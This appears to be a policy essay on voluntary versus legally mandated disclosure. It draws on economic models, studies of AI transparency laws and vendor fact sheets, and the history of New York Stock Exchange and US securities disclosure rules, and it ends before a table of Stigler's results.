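| 0.8 | 8 | 6.4 | 8 | Publish 8 items |

When a law is unlikely to pass, a little voluntary action by firms is enough to dissuade campaigners from pushing for it. When it is very likely to pass, firms will spend a lot to prevent it. In between, preempting the law is already expensive, but there is still a fair chance it won't pass, so firms do nothing. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that an issue might go through these stages as a law becomes more likely, with some voluntary action early on, then a quiet period, then a second burst.

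Firms may also be unsure how much it would cost campaigners to organise. Lyon and Maxwell simulated an industry under threat of a law that would require 0.5 units of pollution control. When organising was fairly expensive on average, the industry raised its voluntary effort from 0.32 to 0.37 as it became less certain of the cost, to guard against the chance that campaigners could organise cheaply. When organising was cheap on average, the industry cut its effort from 0.45 to 0.39 as uncertainty grew. Only the full legal requirement would have stopped the campaigners with the lowest costs, so the industry did just enough to deter those with high costs.

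This goes against the usual advice, which Lyon and Maxwell trace to the OECD and others, that a threat should be strong and credible. But this doesn't mean a vague threat is enough. In both sets of simulations, a campaign had a 0.9 chance of winning the law once it began. In the second set, lowering that chance to 0.8 would have led the industry to do nothing.

### Leaving the work to other firms

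A threat usually hangs over a whole industry, and each firm would like the others to remove it. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to cut the total from 20 to 16 and will impose a tax of $4 a unit on both firms if they don't do it themselves. If both take part, each cuts its emissions to 8. If only one does, it must cut to 6 to meet the target alone. Their profits in dollars are:

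| | Firm B takes part | Firm B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A takes part** | 96 each | A gets 84, B gets 100 |
| **Firm A does nothing** | A gets 100, B gets 84 | 64 each, after tax |

If B takes part, A earns more by doing nothing. If B does nothing, A earns 84 by meeting the target alone, compared with 64 under the tax. So one firm meets the target while the other benefits without contributing, and the model doesn't determine which firm does the work.

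In a larger industry, the firms that take part form the smallest group that still gains by avoiding the tax. Each firm stays because the group would collapse if it left, and the tax would follow. But the arrangement can fail to start. If the target in the two-firm example is 12 units instead of 16, a firm that does all the work earns $36, the same as it would earn under the tax, so both firms may do nothing.

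Free riding also undermines the claim that voluntary action is cheaper. Each further cut costs a firm more than the one before, so having one firm make all the cuts costs more than splitting them. The two firms together earn $184 when one makes all the cuts, compared with $192 before tax when each makes half. The industry still prefers the voluntary route because it avoids the tax, but society pays more for the same result. Dawson and Segerson don't conclude that the tax is better overall, since their model leaves out possible benefits of voluntary agreements, such as better cooperation and less political resistance.

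Several economists have studied ways to limit free riding. Brau and Carraro (2011), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, find that requiring a minimum number of participants can make an agreement possible where participants gain more from it than outsiders do. Also requiring a minimum contribution from each participant may improve welfare further. Kotchen and Segerson, in *The Use of Group-Level Approaches to Environmental and Natural Resource Policy*, stress strong rewards or penalties and a group with some way to make its members cooperate. A trade association that can discipline its members might qualify. Maxwell and colleagues argue that antitrust law should let firms coordinate on voluntary action, because otherwise each will do too little.

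### When the industry supplies information

A threat of regulation produces a good standard only if firms think the law is fairly likely to pass and the regulator bargains hard, without easing off as soon as firms take a voluntary step. Enough firms must take part, and somebody must be able to tell whether they have kept their word. The threat must also last, because polluters who have met a target will stop making the effort if the threat lapses and they can undo what they did, as Segerson and Wu (2006) point out in *Nonpoint pollution control*.

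These conditions are harder to meet when the goal is disclosure rather than lower emissions. One factory can cut its emissions further to make up for another that does nothing, but a firm can't disclose a competitor's private information. If seven firms in ten follow a reporting standard, readers still learn nothing new about the other three, which may well have the most to hide. An industry-wide target of the kind that Dawson and Segerson study would not account for this, so a threat over disclosure needs to apply to each firm. But a standard that lists what every firm should report does make omissions easier to notice, and readers can then draw the suspicious conclusions that unraveling depends on.

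Pollution is sometimes hard to trace too. Segerson and Wu consider farms that drain into the same lake, where a regulator can't see what each farm releases but can test the water. The regulator threatens to tax all the farmers if the lake misses a water-quality target. The threat alone can persuade them to meet the target at the lowest total cost. Some may still free ride if the tax applies only to future pollution, but a suitably designed tax that also covers the period when they missed the target prevents this.

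Disclosure rarely has an equivalent of the lake, since counting published items doesn't reveal what firms left out. The closest option might be to inspect the records of a few randomly chosen firms and press for an industry-wide law if the inspectors find serious omissions.

Without some such check, the public may accept a bad deal because it looks good. In the original example, the public could expect five items by waiting for the law. Firms agree to report six, and the public takes that promise at face value, but the firms deliver only 70% of the items honestly. The public gets 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 items and would have done better to wait. If it had known about the shortfall in advance, it could have asked for eight items and received 5.6 honest ones. Firms might well have agreed to that, since they usually lose little by leaving something out.

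This comparison assumes that firms would report honestly under a law. If they were as evasive under a law as under the voluntary deal, waiting would yield an average of 3.5 honest items (0.5 × 10 × 0.7), and the deal would be better. The choice between a deal and a law therefore depends heavily on whether legal penalties make firms more truthful.

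## The case for a legal duty, and the doubt that disclosure helps at all

In *Mandatory Disclosure as a Solution to Agency Problems* (1995), Mahoney observes that most sellers don't have to tell buyers anything in particular about their products, as long as they avoid false claims. Companies that sell securities to the public are an exception in most developed countries, where the law requires them to disclose information. Supporters of such laws argue that markets produce too little information, that managers often have something to hide, that readers need reports they can compare, and that only a law can punish a firm for staying silent. Sceptics doubt that disclosure achieves much, whether or not a law requires it.

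### Information as a public good

Economists call information a public good because one person can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Suppose an analyst could spend $50,000 investigating a company and produce findings worth $500,000 to investors collectively. Once the analyst starts trading, the share price moves and other traders learn from it, so the analyst earns only $40,000, less than the investigation cost. Analysts can also waste money by duplicating each other's work. If 100 analysts each spend $1,000 working out the same sales figure, they spend $100,000 on something the company could have published for $5,000. Mahoney credits the fullest version of this argument to the law professor John Coffee, who in 1984 defended mandated disclosure as a remedy for both problems.

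Disclosure may also cost a firm more than it costs society. Suppose publishing a figure costs a firm 10, of which 3 goes on staff and auditors and 7 is profit lost to a competitor that learns from the figure. The competitor gains that 7, so the two firms together lose only 3. Suppose also that the figure is worth 5 to investors, who would pay that much more for the firm's shares. The firm still keeps it secret, although publishing would leave everyone together better off by 2. A law could correct this, but it would do less good if firms that can't keep secrets put less effort into discovering anything worth hiding.

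Mahoney doubts that a law solves either problem. By the time a company files its report with the SEC, the share price usually reflects the contents already, so traders have already spent money finding them out. He also thinks managers can't conceal much about a business for long. If a factory's orders suddenly jump, its suppliers, banks and unions notice within days. In one anecdote he repeats, the investor Warren Buffett judged whether a scandal had damaged American Express by counting the restaurant customers who paid with its traveler's checks. This argument is good for sales figures but weaker for facts that leave few traces outside the firm, such as the result of an internal safety test.

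### Managers with something to hide

Mahoney prefers a narrower justification for a legal duty, based on the conflicts of interest of promoters, the people who set up companies and sell shares in them. Suppose a promoter buys a mine for $50,000, forms a company and picks its directors. The company raises $200,000 from the public and pays it all to the promoter for the mine. Investors expect the directors to bargain on their behalf, but the directors owe their seats to the promoter. If the promoter has to disclose his interest in the deal, investors can refuse to take part or insist that someone independent negotiate the price.

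Economists call the losses from such conflicts agency costs, since they arise when an agent acts for somebody else. These losses continue after a company is established, because managers can overpay themselves or sell their own property to the company. A controlling shareholder can do much the same at the expense of the other owners. Such managers and shareholders benefit from secrecy, and they often decide what the company publishes.

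Mahoney accepts that honest promoters would volunteer these facts without a law if investors were alert enough, and notes that the London Stock Exchange already required new companies to disclose some of them in the late nineteenth century. His case for a law is therefore only that nearly all investors would ask for the same few facts, so a single rule saves each company and its investors the trouble of negotiating over them.

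He wants the duty to go little further than that. Facts about self-dealing are few, cheap to produce and much the same in every firm. The facts that determine a firm's value are far more numerous and vary between firms, so any general rule will require irrelevant material from some firms and miss the most important topic at others. Capability evaluations fall between these two kinds. An AI developer can cheaply publish the results of tests it has already run, but the tests that matter most will differ between models and change as models improve.

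### Reports that readers can compare

A model's score depends heavily on how testers run the test, so each AI developer has a reason to choose the method that makes its own model look good. A common format would prevent this.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data but sets no common format for them. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, think this will make compliance very hard to monitor. They point out that California's privacy disclosures also lacked a standard format, and that critics called them "functionally useless". The European Union, by contrast, has issued a template for the data summaries that its AI Act requires.

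An industry body can also write a template, so comparability alone doesn't justify a law. Unlike an industry template, a law stops a firm from leaving out the one row of the table where it looks bad.

### Penalties for falsehood and silence

A firm that lies in a voluntary report may already face a fraud lawsuit, but fraud can be hard to prove. Mahoney recounts how the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in *Derry v Peek* (1889) that investors suing over a misleading prospectus had to show that the directors intended to deceive them. Parliament responded in 1890 by making directors liable for misstatements even if they had not intended to deceive. The US Securities Act of 1933 went further and made the company itself liable for material inaccuracies, however careful it had been.

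A duty to disclose can also reach firms that say nothing, and it still applies when a firm would prefer to stop reporting. Suppose a developer has a bad test result that would cost it $10 million in sales if it became public. Under a voluntary standard, the developer does best to leave the result out if it ignores the harm to its reputation from being found out, because at worst the result emerges anyway and it loses the same $10 million.

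Now suppose a law adds a fine of $50 million for concealment. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the result, hiding it costs the developer on average

0.1 × ($10 million + $50 million) = $6 million

This is less than the $10 million the developer would lose by publishing the result, so it still hides it. If inspectors have a 30% chance of finding the result, hiding it costs $18 million on average, and the developer publishes. A law with a large fine but few inspectors may therefore work no better than a pledge.

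### What a mandate costs

Firms have to pay for the reports. Mahoney suspects that some managers divide their overheads between regions or product lines only because the SEC's rules require it. Such costs are hardest on small firms. A report that costs $1 million to prepare would equal 5% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 million, but only 0.01% for a company with sales of $10 billion.

Disclosure can also make a company's share price less useful to its own managers. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Is Silence Golden?* (2018), Sudarshan Jayaraman and Joanna Wu argue that managers learn from the share price because investors may know more than managers do about demand and competition. A US accounting standard issued in 1997 required companies to report results for each part of their business. That reduced the advantage of well-informed traders, who traded less, and the share price then became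 less useful to managers. When planning investment, the companies affected by the standard reduced their reliance on the share price by 18% more than other companies did. Jayaraman and Wu warn against treating this as a general case against disclosure rules. The figure also doesn't measure how much money the companies lost.

Liability can make reports vaguer, because firms can protect themselves from lawsuits by publishing very little. Grossman worried about the opposite response, that firms would publish far too much. Shen and colleagues explain that a developer that describes its training data candidly under AB 2013 may give copyright owners evidence against it. Suppose a candid summary raises the chance of losing a $10 million lawsuit by one percentage point. The summary then costs the developer $100,000 on average, while the maximum penalty for breaking the law is $2,500 per violation.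 Unless a court counts many violations, the developer loses less money by breaking the law.

OpenAI responded to AB 2013 with a short document that describes its data sources in general terms. Google posted a similarly brief one covering all its generative AI services, but acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. xAI sued to block the law, claiming that it compels speech and destroys trade secrets.

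Disclosure rules also become outdated. Mahoney wrote in 1995 that the American system had been shaped by sixty years of shifting theories and no longer reflected any one of them. The problem is likely to be worse in AI, where a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones may be useless once every model passes it. This favours industry standards, which are quicker to rewrite than laws, though a law can be made quicker to update by letting a regulator set the details.

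Finally, firms can leave the regulated market. US law exempts securities sold privately, so a company can avoid the disclosure rules by raising money from wealthy investors or institutions. That may do little harm if those investors can look after themselves. But an AI disclosure law that applied only to models released to the public would miss a dangerous model that a developer used only internally.

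### Why disclosure may change nothing

Sceptics think the choice between a law and a voluntary standard matters less than whether anyone can use what firms disclose. Shen and colleagues describe three ways policies on AI training data fail. Lawmakers may require the wrong information for their purpose, nobody may check what firms report, or accurate reports may not change what firms do.

A law can also require the wrong information. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their training data includes copyrighted works, but a novelist can't learn from a general "yes" whether a developer used a particular book. To find out, the novelist would need to be able to search the data, which the law doesn't require developers to allow. Industry pressure can evidently weaken a law as well as a voluntary standard. Earlier drafts of AB 2013 were somewhat stronger, but after opponents objected, legislators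 replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and let developers give the amount of data as a general range.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the lack of checking with food labels, which advocates of AI transparency often hold up as a model. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless gave up random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions against misleading labels. These figures are old and don't show how inaccurate the labels were, but they show that a legal duty can exist for decades without much enforcement. AI disclosures are harder to verify than food labels, because a laboratory can test a box of cereal, while an outsider with access only to a finished model usually can't tell what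 data it was trained on.

AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to enforce it under a general law on unfair competition, with little AI expertise to draw on. The European law looks stronger as written, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Even accurate reports may have no effect. Americans taking out a home loan can face 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and don't stop predatory lending. Readers who understand a report may have no better product to choose, as when every AI company trains its models on most of the internet. Firms may also respond in ways that lawmakers didn't want. After US law required labels to disclose sesame, an allergen, food makers reported it in more products, because they were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting than for under-reporting.

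These are well-chosen failures rather than a representative sample of disclosure laws, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Shen and colleagues would keep disclosure, but they want each law to have a clear purpose, a standard format and an agency with the resources to enforce it. They also think disclosures should serve journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret them for everyone else.

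### What AI vendors told public buyers

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined what happens when buyers ask for information and sellers decide how much to give. They studied the AI FactSheet, a form written by the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. The form has 23 open-ended questions for companies that sell AI systems to governments, and the Coalition keeps a registry of the answers. No law requires companies to complete the form, but vendors must do so to join the Coalition.

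The researchers collected 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers separately scored the forms on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, and then settled their disagreements. The scale measures how much a vendor disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true.

| Topic | Result among 39 forms |
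|---|---|
| Intended use | 16 received the top score |
| Training data | 22 received the lowest score |
| Performance | 21 reported no results |

Of the 21 forms without performance results, 18 mentioned some measure of performance but gave no number. One vendor that gave a number reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is of little use to a buyer without a description of the test. No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, so buyers had no good way to compare products.

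The interviews help explain the gaps. Vendors saw the form as a chance to advertise, especially since the Coalition had made the registry searchable. They worried that competitors would read their answers, either in the registry or through public records requests. Some couldn't answer because they had built their products on another company's model and didn't know what data it was trained on. These vendors resemble the uninformed firms in Dye's model, and their presence makes it easier for others to stay silent.

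These results fit poorly with the theory of unraveling, which assumes that buyers are suspicious of sellers who withhold information. Some officials did want details about training data, but one said that they cared only about how a product solved their problem. Many agencies also lacked the expertise to interpret a technical answer. A vendor that withholds a figure has little reason to fear suspicion from a buyer who wouldn't have understood it.

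Kuehnert and colleagues still found the form useful for starting a conversation. One official said a vendor answered as best it could because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. The researchers advise governments to also use independent audits, pilot projects and their own tests to judge quality. They leave open whether a law would have produced better answers, and their study can't show this because it had no comparison group of vendors under a legal duty. Most of the vendors they interviewed were small companies, which may have fewer staff to prepare reports than the largest AI developers.

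### Questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement about voluntary and mandated disclosure comes down to four questions that evidence could help to answer.

1. Do firms hide bad news unless a law compels them to reveal it? If unraveling works, a new law should produce few surprises. If managers have been hiding losses or self-dealing, it should bring out facts that change what people think of those firms.

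2. Does a threat of regulation change what firms publish, and how credible must it be? Bargaining models suggest that firms offer little when a law is unlikely to pass. If so, disclosure should improve as a law becomes more likely and slip back once the danger has passed.

3. Does a legal duty add information or only paper? Longer reports would not settle this. Better evidence would be that readers can predict something they couldn't predict before, or that firms change their behaviour because outsiders can now see it.

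4. Do lessons from investors' markets hold where the harm falls on third parties? Investors can refuse to buy shares in a secretive company, and they can pay analysts to read its reports. Someone injured by a dangerous AI model may never have dealt with its developer, so that person's suspicion costs the developer nothing. A voluntary system that works well for investors could therefore still fail to protect the public.

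## Stock exchange disclosure under threat of regulation, 1900 to 1934

Before 1933, no general federal law required American industrial companies to publish their accounts, but the New York Stock Exchange persuaded most of its listed companies to publish some. It did so while state and federal politicians repeatedly threatened to regulate the Exchange. This makes it a useful but imperfect test of whether the threat of regulation produces disclosure, because companies were also under pressure to disclose from investors and state laws.

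The Exchange had first asked for accounts in 1869, according to *Early Mandatory Disclosure Regulations* (Hilke, 1984), a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission. The request came from the Committee on Stock List, which examined companies' applications to join the list. From 1900 the committee tried to get a separate disclosure agreement from each company that applied. But a company could avoid these requests if its shares traded in the Exchange's "unlisted department", which asked for no information.

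### The Hughes committee

Charles Evans Hughes, the governor of New York, appointed a committee in December 1908, a year after a financial panic, to suggest changes to the laws on speculation. *Report of Governor Hughes' Committee on Speculation in Securities and Commodities* (1909) recommended that listed companies file frequent balance sheets and income accounts that the public could inspect. The committee also wanted companies newly applying for listing to state how much of their stock they had issued for cash and how much for property, and what commission they had paid to promoters. These are the facts about self-dealing that Mahoney thinks a law should cover. The report also called for the Exchange to abolish its unlisted department, except for temporary issues.

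The committee addressed these proposals to the Exchange, not the legislature. Some people had urged it to recommend that the state incorporate the Exchange, which would have put the Exchange more firmly under the courts. Most members of the committee advised against this, because a private association could punish a broker at once, while a corporation would face legal delays. But they warned that if the Exchange neglected to prevent further wrongdoing, voters would demand that the state incorporate and supervise it. They had reason to doubt the brokers, who often overlooked one another's misconduct out of comradeship.

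The Exchange closed the unlisted department in 1910. This is the best evidence from the period that a threat could change disclosure, because the committee had asked for this specific reform the year before. Hilke reports that most of the affected companies then applied for a full listing. The threat was aimed at the Exchange, but the companies applied because they wanted to keep the market for their shares. Few trade associations can exclude a firm from anything so valuable.

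The Exchange made slower progress with regular accounts. During the 1910s it obtained reporting agreements from most companies, but newer and smaller ones complied best, and some large, long-established ones resisted.

### Congress and the states

In 1912 and 1913 a congressional subcommittee under Arsène Pujo investigated the "Money Trust", the supposed control of American finance by a few bankers. According to the SEC Historical Society, the investigation revealed that Exchange officials had known of price manipulation and done nothing. Critics again called for the Exchange to be incorporated, and lawmakers again decided that its private discipline was too useful to lose. Stock Exchange reforms were also introduced in the New York State Senate in February 1913, according to a question in Hansard (1913), the record of the British Parliament.

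The Exchange responded with only a small change on disclosure. It required companies to publish their dividend decisions, so that insiders would have less chance to trade on them first. The threat may have been weak because lawmakers had concluded that they needed the Exchange.

Kansas passed a securities law in 1911 that required companies to disclose information to the state before selling securities there. Other states passed similar "blue sky laws" during the decade. The magazine Financial History (2019) credits state laws with pushing the Exchange to act before the government did, but its examples concern trading rather than company reports. In 1913 the Exchange banned matching buy and sell orders placed to create a false price. In 1917 it banned members from buying the next day's headlines from newspaper reporters, and a year later it banned the deliberate spreading of rumours. The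 magazine finds little evidence that anyone enforced these rules.

Most of the detailed accounting rules came in the 1920s:

| Years | Outside pressure | What the Exchange did about disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1909–10 | Hughes committee | Closed the unlisted department |
| 1911–19 | Pujo investigation and the first blue sky laws | Required notice of dividends and obtained reporting agreements from most companies |
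| 1920–28 | More state laws | Sought quarterly earnings, fuller accounts, depreciation figures and outside audits |
| 1929–33 | The crash and Senate hearings | Asked for details of subsidiaries and any other reasonable information |

The Pujo investigation is a poor explanation for rules the Exchange adopted more than a decade later, during a boom. Mahoney's theory explains them better, because the Exchange stood to gain if the new investors trusted company accounts. But state regulation was still a threat. Hilke's notes show that 23 states passed a new securities statute between 1921 and 1929, although New York's was mainly a law against fraud. The Exchange was also worried about its reputation. In the mid-1920s it added the phrase "in the public interest" to its constitution and opened its gallery to visitors, and the SEC Historical Society thinks it put more energy into public relations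 than into reform.

### What a listed company had to file

James Edward Meeker, the Exchange's economist, reprinted its requirements from the end of the decade in an appendix to *The work of the Stock Exchange* (1930). The requirements placed obligations on a company when it applied for listing and for as long as it stayed listed.

| When | What the company had to file or publish |
|---|---|
| On applying | Its charter, by-laws and leases; details of its shares and debts; an outside lawyer's opinion that the issue was legal; an engineer's report on its property; certified copies of its accounts; and a statement of how widely its shares were held |
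| Each year | A balance sheet, an income statement and a statement of accumulated profits, at least 15 days before the annual meeting |
| During the year | Earnings statements, as often as it had agreed with the committee |
| After a major change | Notice of a change in the nature of its business, or of a sale of property or subsidiaries that affected its finances |
| On demand | Any reasonable information the Exchange asked for |

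Some industries had to disclose more. According to Meeker, mining companies had to report, among other things, their ore reserves and, where available, five years of production figures. Oil companies had to give the number and depth of their wells. Investment trusts, which hold shares in other companies, had to list their holdings every year and could put no more than about 10% of them under "Miscellaneous".

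Several rules dealt with ways of hiding bad news in accurate accounts. Suppose a parent company earned $5 million while its subsidiary lost $4 million. If the parent published only its own accounts, investors would see a profit of $5 million for a group that had made $1 million. The listing agreement required the parent to combine the accounts or publish the subsidiary's separately. The parent also had to reveal whether any subsidiary had missed interest payments or fallen behind on certain dividends. The rule applied only where the parent held a majority of the votes, so investors might still not learn of a 49% stake in a failing company.

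Another rule in the agreement applied when a company received a dividend in shares instead of cash. The company could report no more income from the shares than the issuing company had deducted from its profits for them. If the issuer deducted $1 million for shares that would sell for $3 million, the recipient could report only $1 million. Without the rule, it might have reported $3 million.

The New York Stock Exchange charged a low listing fee. Its *Requirements for original listing* set the fee at $100 per $1 million of stock, so a company listing $20 million paid $2,000 plus the cost of printing. The expense of preparing accounts and the risk that competitors would read them probably mattered more to companies.

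### Gaps in the rules

The Exchange didn't apply these requirements equally. It wanted every company to report its earnings quarterly, but Meeker admits that it couldn't always get them to. Seasonal businesses claimed that quarterly figures would mislead investors. Others feared helping unlisted competitors that published little or nothing, the kind of cost in Verrecchia's model. Companies that had listed years earlier could keep to their old agreements, some of which required only one report a year. U.S. Steel, by contrast, disclosed more than the Exchange required.

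Meeker insisted that the Exchange "has and seeks no power" over American companies and could use only moral suasion. He argued that companies would refuse to list if its rules became excessive. Companies could list elsewhere. The Hughes committee reported in 1909 that the Consolidated Stock Exchange handled nearly a quarter as many shares as the main exchange. Companies very rarely listed under the Consolidated's own requirements, however, because it mostly traded shares already listed on the larger exchange. By 1930 the main rival was the New York Curb, a former street market that had moved indoors and become the country's second-largest exchange by volume. Exchanges had also opened in Detroit, Los Angeles and other cities.

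When the Exchange closed its unlisted department, most companies disclosed more rather than lose their place on the Exchange, which suggests that Meeker underestimated its power. The Exchange also had good reason to describe itself as weak if it wanted to avoid offending its customers and being blamed for what they did.

The Exchange also had too few people to examine what companies sent in. An eight-man committee that met on Mondays was responsible for 759 listing applications between the start of January 1929 and the crash in late October, or about 18 for each of the 42 Mondays. The committee had staff, but eight men could hardly have studied each company closely. They also didn't vouch for the companies' figures. The Hughes committee had advised both the state and the Exchange against verifying companies' statements, for fear that investors would trust the securities too much.

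The rules also did not cover new issues when many investors first bought them. Bankers usually sold an issue to the public before the company applied to list it, and Meeker stressed that the Exchange had no part in that sale. These investors relied on whatever the bankers chose to put in their prospectus.

The Exchange was least willing to act where its own members made money. In a stock pool, a few traders quietly bought a company's shares and then traded them among themselves to raise the price. Outsiders saw the price rising on the ticker tape and bought, and the pool sold to them before the price fell. This could happen even if the company published perfect accounts. The president of the Exchange claimed that he could do little about pools. The SEC Historical Society agrees, and gives the reason that the floor traders and specialists who dominated the governing committee regarded pools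 as a perk of the job. Mahoney acknowledged this conflict of interest among members.

### The crash and the 1934 Act

After the market crashed in October 1929, the Exchange again tightened its requirements for companies. It required them to disclose their holdings in subsidiaries left out of their combined accounts, and it suspended or removed a few companies. But it refused President Herbert Hoover's explicit request to ban stock pools.

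The refusal makes sense if the Exchange's leaders thought a law was unlikely. Traflet argues in *Lessons in Crisis Mismanagement from the 1929 Crash* that Richard Whitney and his allies did not expect the crash to lead to demands for reform. They thought their job was to stop prices falling. Their early reforms were mostly symbolic, such as giving the salesmen known as "customers' men" the more dignified title of broker.

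The threat became much more serious when a Senate committee, with Ferdinand Pecora as its lawyer, investigated Wall Street. Whitney refused to give Pecora's staff information about trading and told them that the Exchange was "a perfect institution". Traflet thinks this persuaded the public that the Exchange was hiding something. By then Congress had passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies selling new securities to publish a detailed prospectus. In February 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to regulate the exchanges too, and Senator Duncan Fletcher drafted a bill that would have put them under the Federal Trade Commission.

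The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 was a compromise. It created the SEC and required exchanges to register with it, but had the exchanges enforce both their own rules and the federal securities laws under the SEC's supervision. The SEC could change an exchange's rules, but Traflet explains that it meant to do so only if the exchange failed to. The drafters left so much to the exchanges for practical reasons, and according to the SEC Historical Society they never seriously considered having officials supervise the exchanges day to day.

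The Committee on Stock List therefore continued its earlier work and took on new duties under the 1934 Act. *Report to the Governing Committee*, by the committee's secretary (Haskell, March 1936), describes both. Six examiners helped companies prepare applications, and analysts compared each company's later reports with what it had promised. The committee also asked companies listed under old agreements to meet the newer requirements, but it could not compel them. Under the Act, it examined the registration statements that companies now had to file, told the SEC which ones it had approved, and wrote to companies about anything missing. Registration was a legal requirement. Some foreign issuers, for example, had until 31 March to register their securities, and the Exchange would have to suspend trading in those that missed the deadline.

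Once the SEC existed, Whitney's faction supported a ban on the pools it had refused to outlaw for Hoover. Traflet sums up the faction's approach as waiting as long as possible to do as little as possible. In a way this worked, since the Exchange kept regulating itself. But by the time the Exchange gave up the pools, a regulator could rewrite its rules, so this hardly counts as a success for voluntary reform.

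### How good the disclosure was

The length of the listing requirements doesn't show how well companies followed them or whether investors benefited. *Investor protection under unregulated financial reporting* (Barton and Waymire, 2004) examined 540 stocks during the crash of October 1929 and found that companies with better financial reporting before the crash lost less of their value.

This is evidence that reporting mattered to investors before the SEC existed, and it fits the view that the market rewards firms that disclose. It is weaker evidence about the threat of regulation, because all of these companies faced the same prospect of a federal law, so the threat can't easily explain why some reported better than others. Some of the differences in reporting may come from the Exchange's own rules, since recently listed companies had usually signed stricter agreements. There is also a selection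 problem, because a healthy company might have survived the crash better whatever it published.

Brent Horton is more critical of the information investors had when they bought a new issue. *In Defense of a Federally Mandated Disclosure System* (Horton 2017) compared 25 prospectuses from the 1910s and 1920s, issued by well-known companies such as Coca-Cola and many smaller ones, with the 27 items that the 1933 Act required. It sided with Congress, which had concluded in 1933 that companies left out the facts that buyers needed, and that this had helped them sell some $25 billion of worthless securities. Several scholars doubt Congress's conclusion, including Mahoney, who has called the idea that disclosure was inadequate "demonstrably wrong".

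Prospectuses of the time were mostly three or four pages long and were written to sell the security. Horton quotes a 1935 survey by the Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation, which found that some were reasonably informative while others contained misstatements, extravagant promises and "poetic references to climate conditions".

Twenty-five prospectuses are a small sample of two decades of securities, and a prospectus could disclose little even if the company later filed full accounts with the Exchange. Still, Horton's finding counts against the idea that suspicious buyers force firms to disclose. Buyers had good reason to be suspicious of a four-page advertisement, but they bought anyway. The finding also counts against the claim that the threat of regulation was enough. That threat had mainly affected the Exchange, which had no control over prospectuses.

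Hilke argues that disclosure in the 1920s wasn't voluntary. He compared the items in the 1933 Act with the state laws in force in January 1920 and found that several states already required companies to disclose nearly all of them in public filings. Kansas and seven other states went further than the Act and required companies to disclose any inside information that might affect the value of the issue. From 1920, railroads also had to send the federal government an annual report, and the form for that year covered 591 aspects of their operations and finances. New York had no disclosure law, but a company that wanted to avoid disclosure would have had to give up selling securities in much of the country.

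Hilke also counts the Exchange's listing rules as mandatory, although they were an industry-led standard, but the state laws matter more to his argument. If a company already had to prepare accounts for Kansas and Virginia, it gave up little by agreeing to publish them in New York, and neither the Exchange nor the threat of federal regulation explains much of its openness. The state laws also cast doubt on the word "unregulated" in Barton and Waymire's title, and on later comparisons that treat the years before 1933 as free of compulsory disclosure.

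State law can't be the whole explanation, though. When Kansas passed its law, the Exchange had been seeking disclosure agreements for more than a decade, and it had closed the unlisted department the year before. The states also had trouble enforcing their rules. A Commerce Department report for the 1933 hearings contained many complaints about enforcement, mostly that violators were hard to catch. Hilke points out that none were about a lack of financial information.

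Hilke and Horton may both be right, because they looked at different documents. A professional trader could find a balance sheet filed in a state office and act on it, and Hilke notes that a few such traders may be enough to move the price. But a shopkeeper deciding whether to buy from a four-page prospectus was unlikely to request the balance sheet from the state office first. On this reading, state law made companies disclose a good deal of information before 1933, but that information did not reach the people who were buying.

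To separate these influences, a researcher would need companies that faced only one of them. Hilke suggests studying securities issued before 1911, or those of companies that were not railroads, had no exchange listing and avoided every state with a disclosure law. Little data survives on either group. Investors might also have drawn conclusions about a company that went to such trouble to avoid disclosure.

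## What compulsory disclosure added in securities markets

The New York Stock Exchange had obtained accounts from most of its companies before Congress passed the laws of the 1930s, so those laws test what compulsion adds to an industry-led standard. A 1964 law applied to companies that no exchange supervised, so it provides a different test, and its results have been clearer.

### What the three laws required

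The Securities Act of 1933 applied to companies selling new securities to the public. They had to register the issue and disclose the material facts, including what underwriters and promoters earned from it. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extended disclosure to companies whose shares already traded on an exchange. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2005), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, divide the duties of these companies into four:

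1. Register with the SEC, giving three years of accounts and the names and pay of directors and officers.
2. File regular financial reports, and report important events as they happen.
3. Before shareholders vote, send them a proxy statement covering the directors' qualifications, executives' pay and any dealings between the company and its directors or officers.
4. Report the shares that directors, officers and large shareholders hold and trade.

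The 1934 Act also made corporate officers liable for hiding or misstating material facts. Zhao, Li and Xu, in *Does Securities Regulation Matter?*, point out that the Act put the burden of proof on the company rather than the investor who sued.

Companies whose shares traded over the counter, through dealers instead of on an exchange, largely escaped these duties. From 1936, those that made a sizeable public offering had to meet the first two. The rest had none of the four, whatever their size. The Harvard law professor Louis Loss wrote that this double standard "glowed with an incandescent illogic". In 1964 Congress extended all four duties to over-the-counter companies with at least $1 million in assets and 750 shareholders, and lowered the shareholder threshold to 500 from 1966.

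### New issues before and after 1933

The economist George Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, asked whether people who bought new shares did better once the SEC oversaw registration. He took new industrial issues worth more than $2.5 million from 1923–28 and more than $5 million from 1949–55, and followed their prices for five years. To remove the effect of general booms and slumps, he divided each share's price change by the market's. A share that rose 50% while the market doubled therefore counted as a loss of 25%. His original averages for common stock, starting from 100, were:

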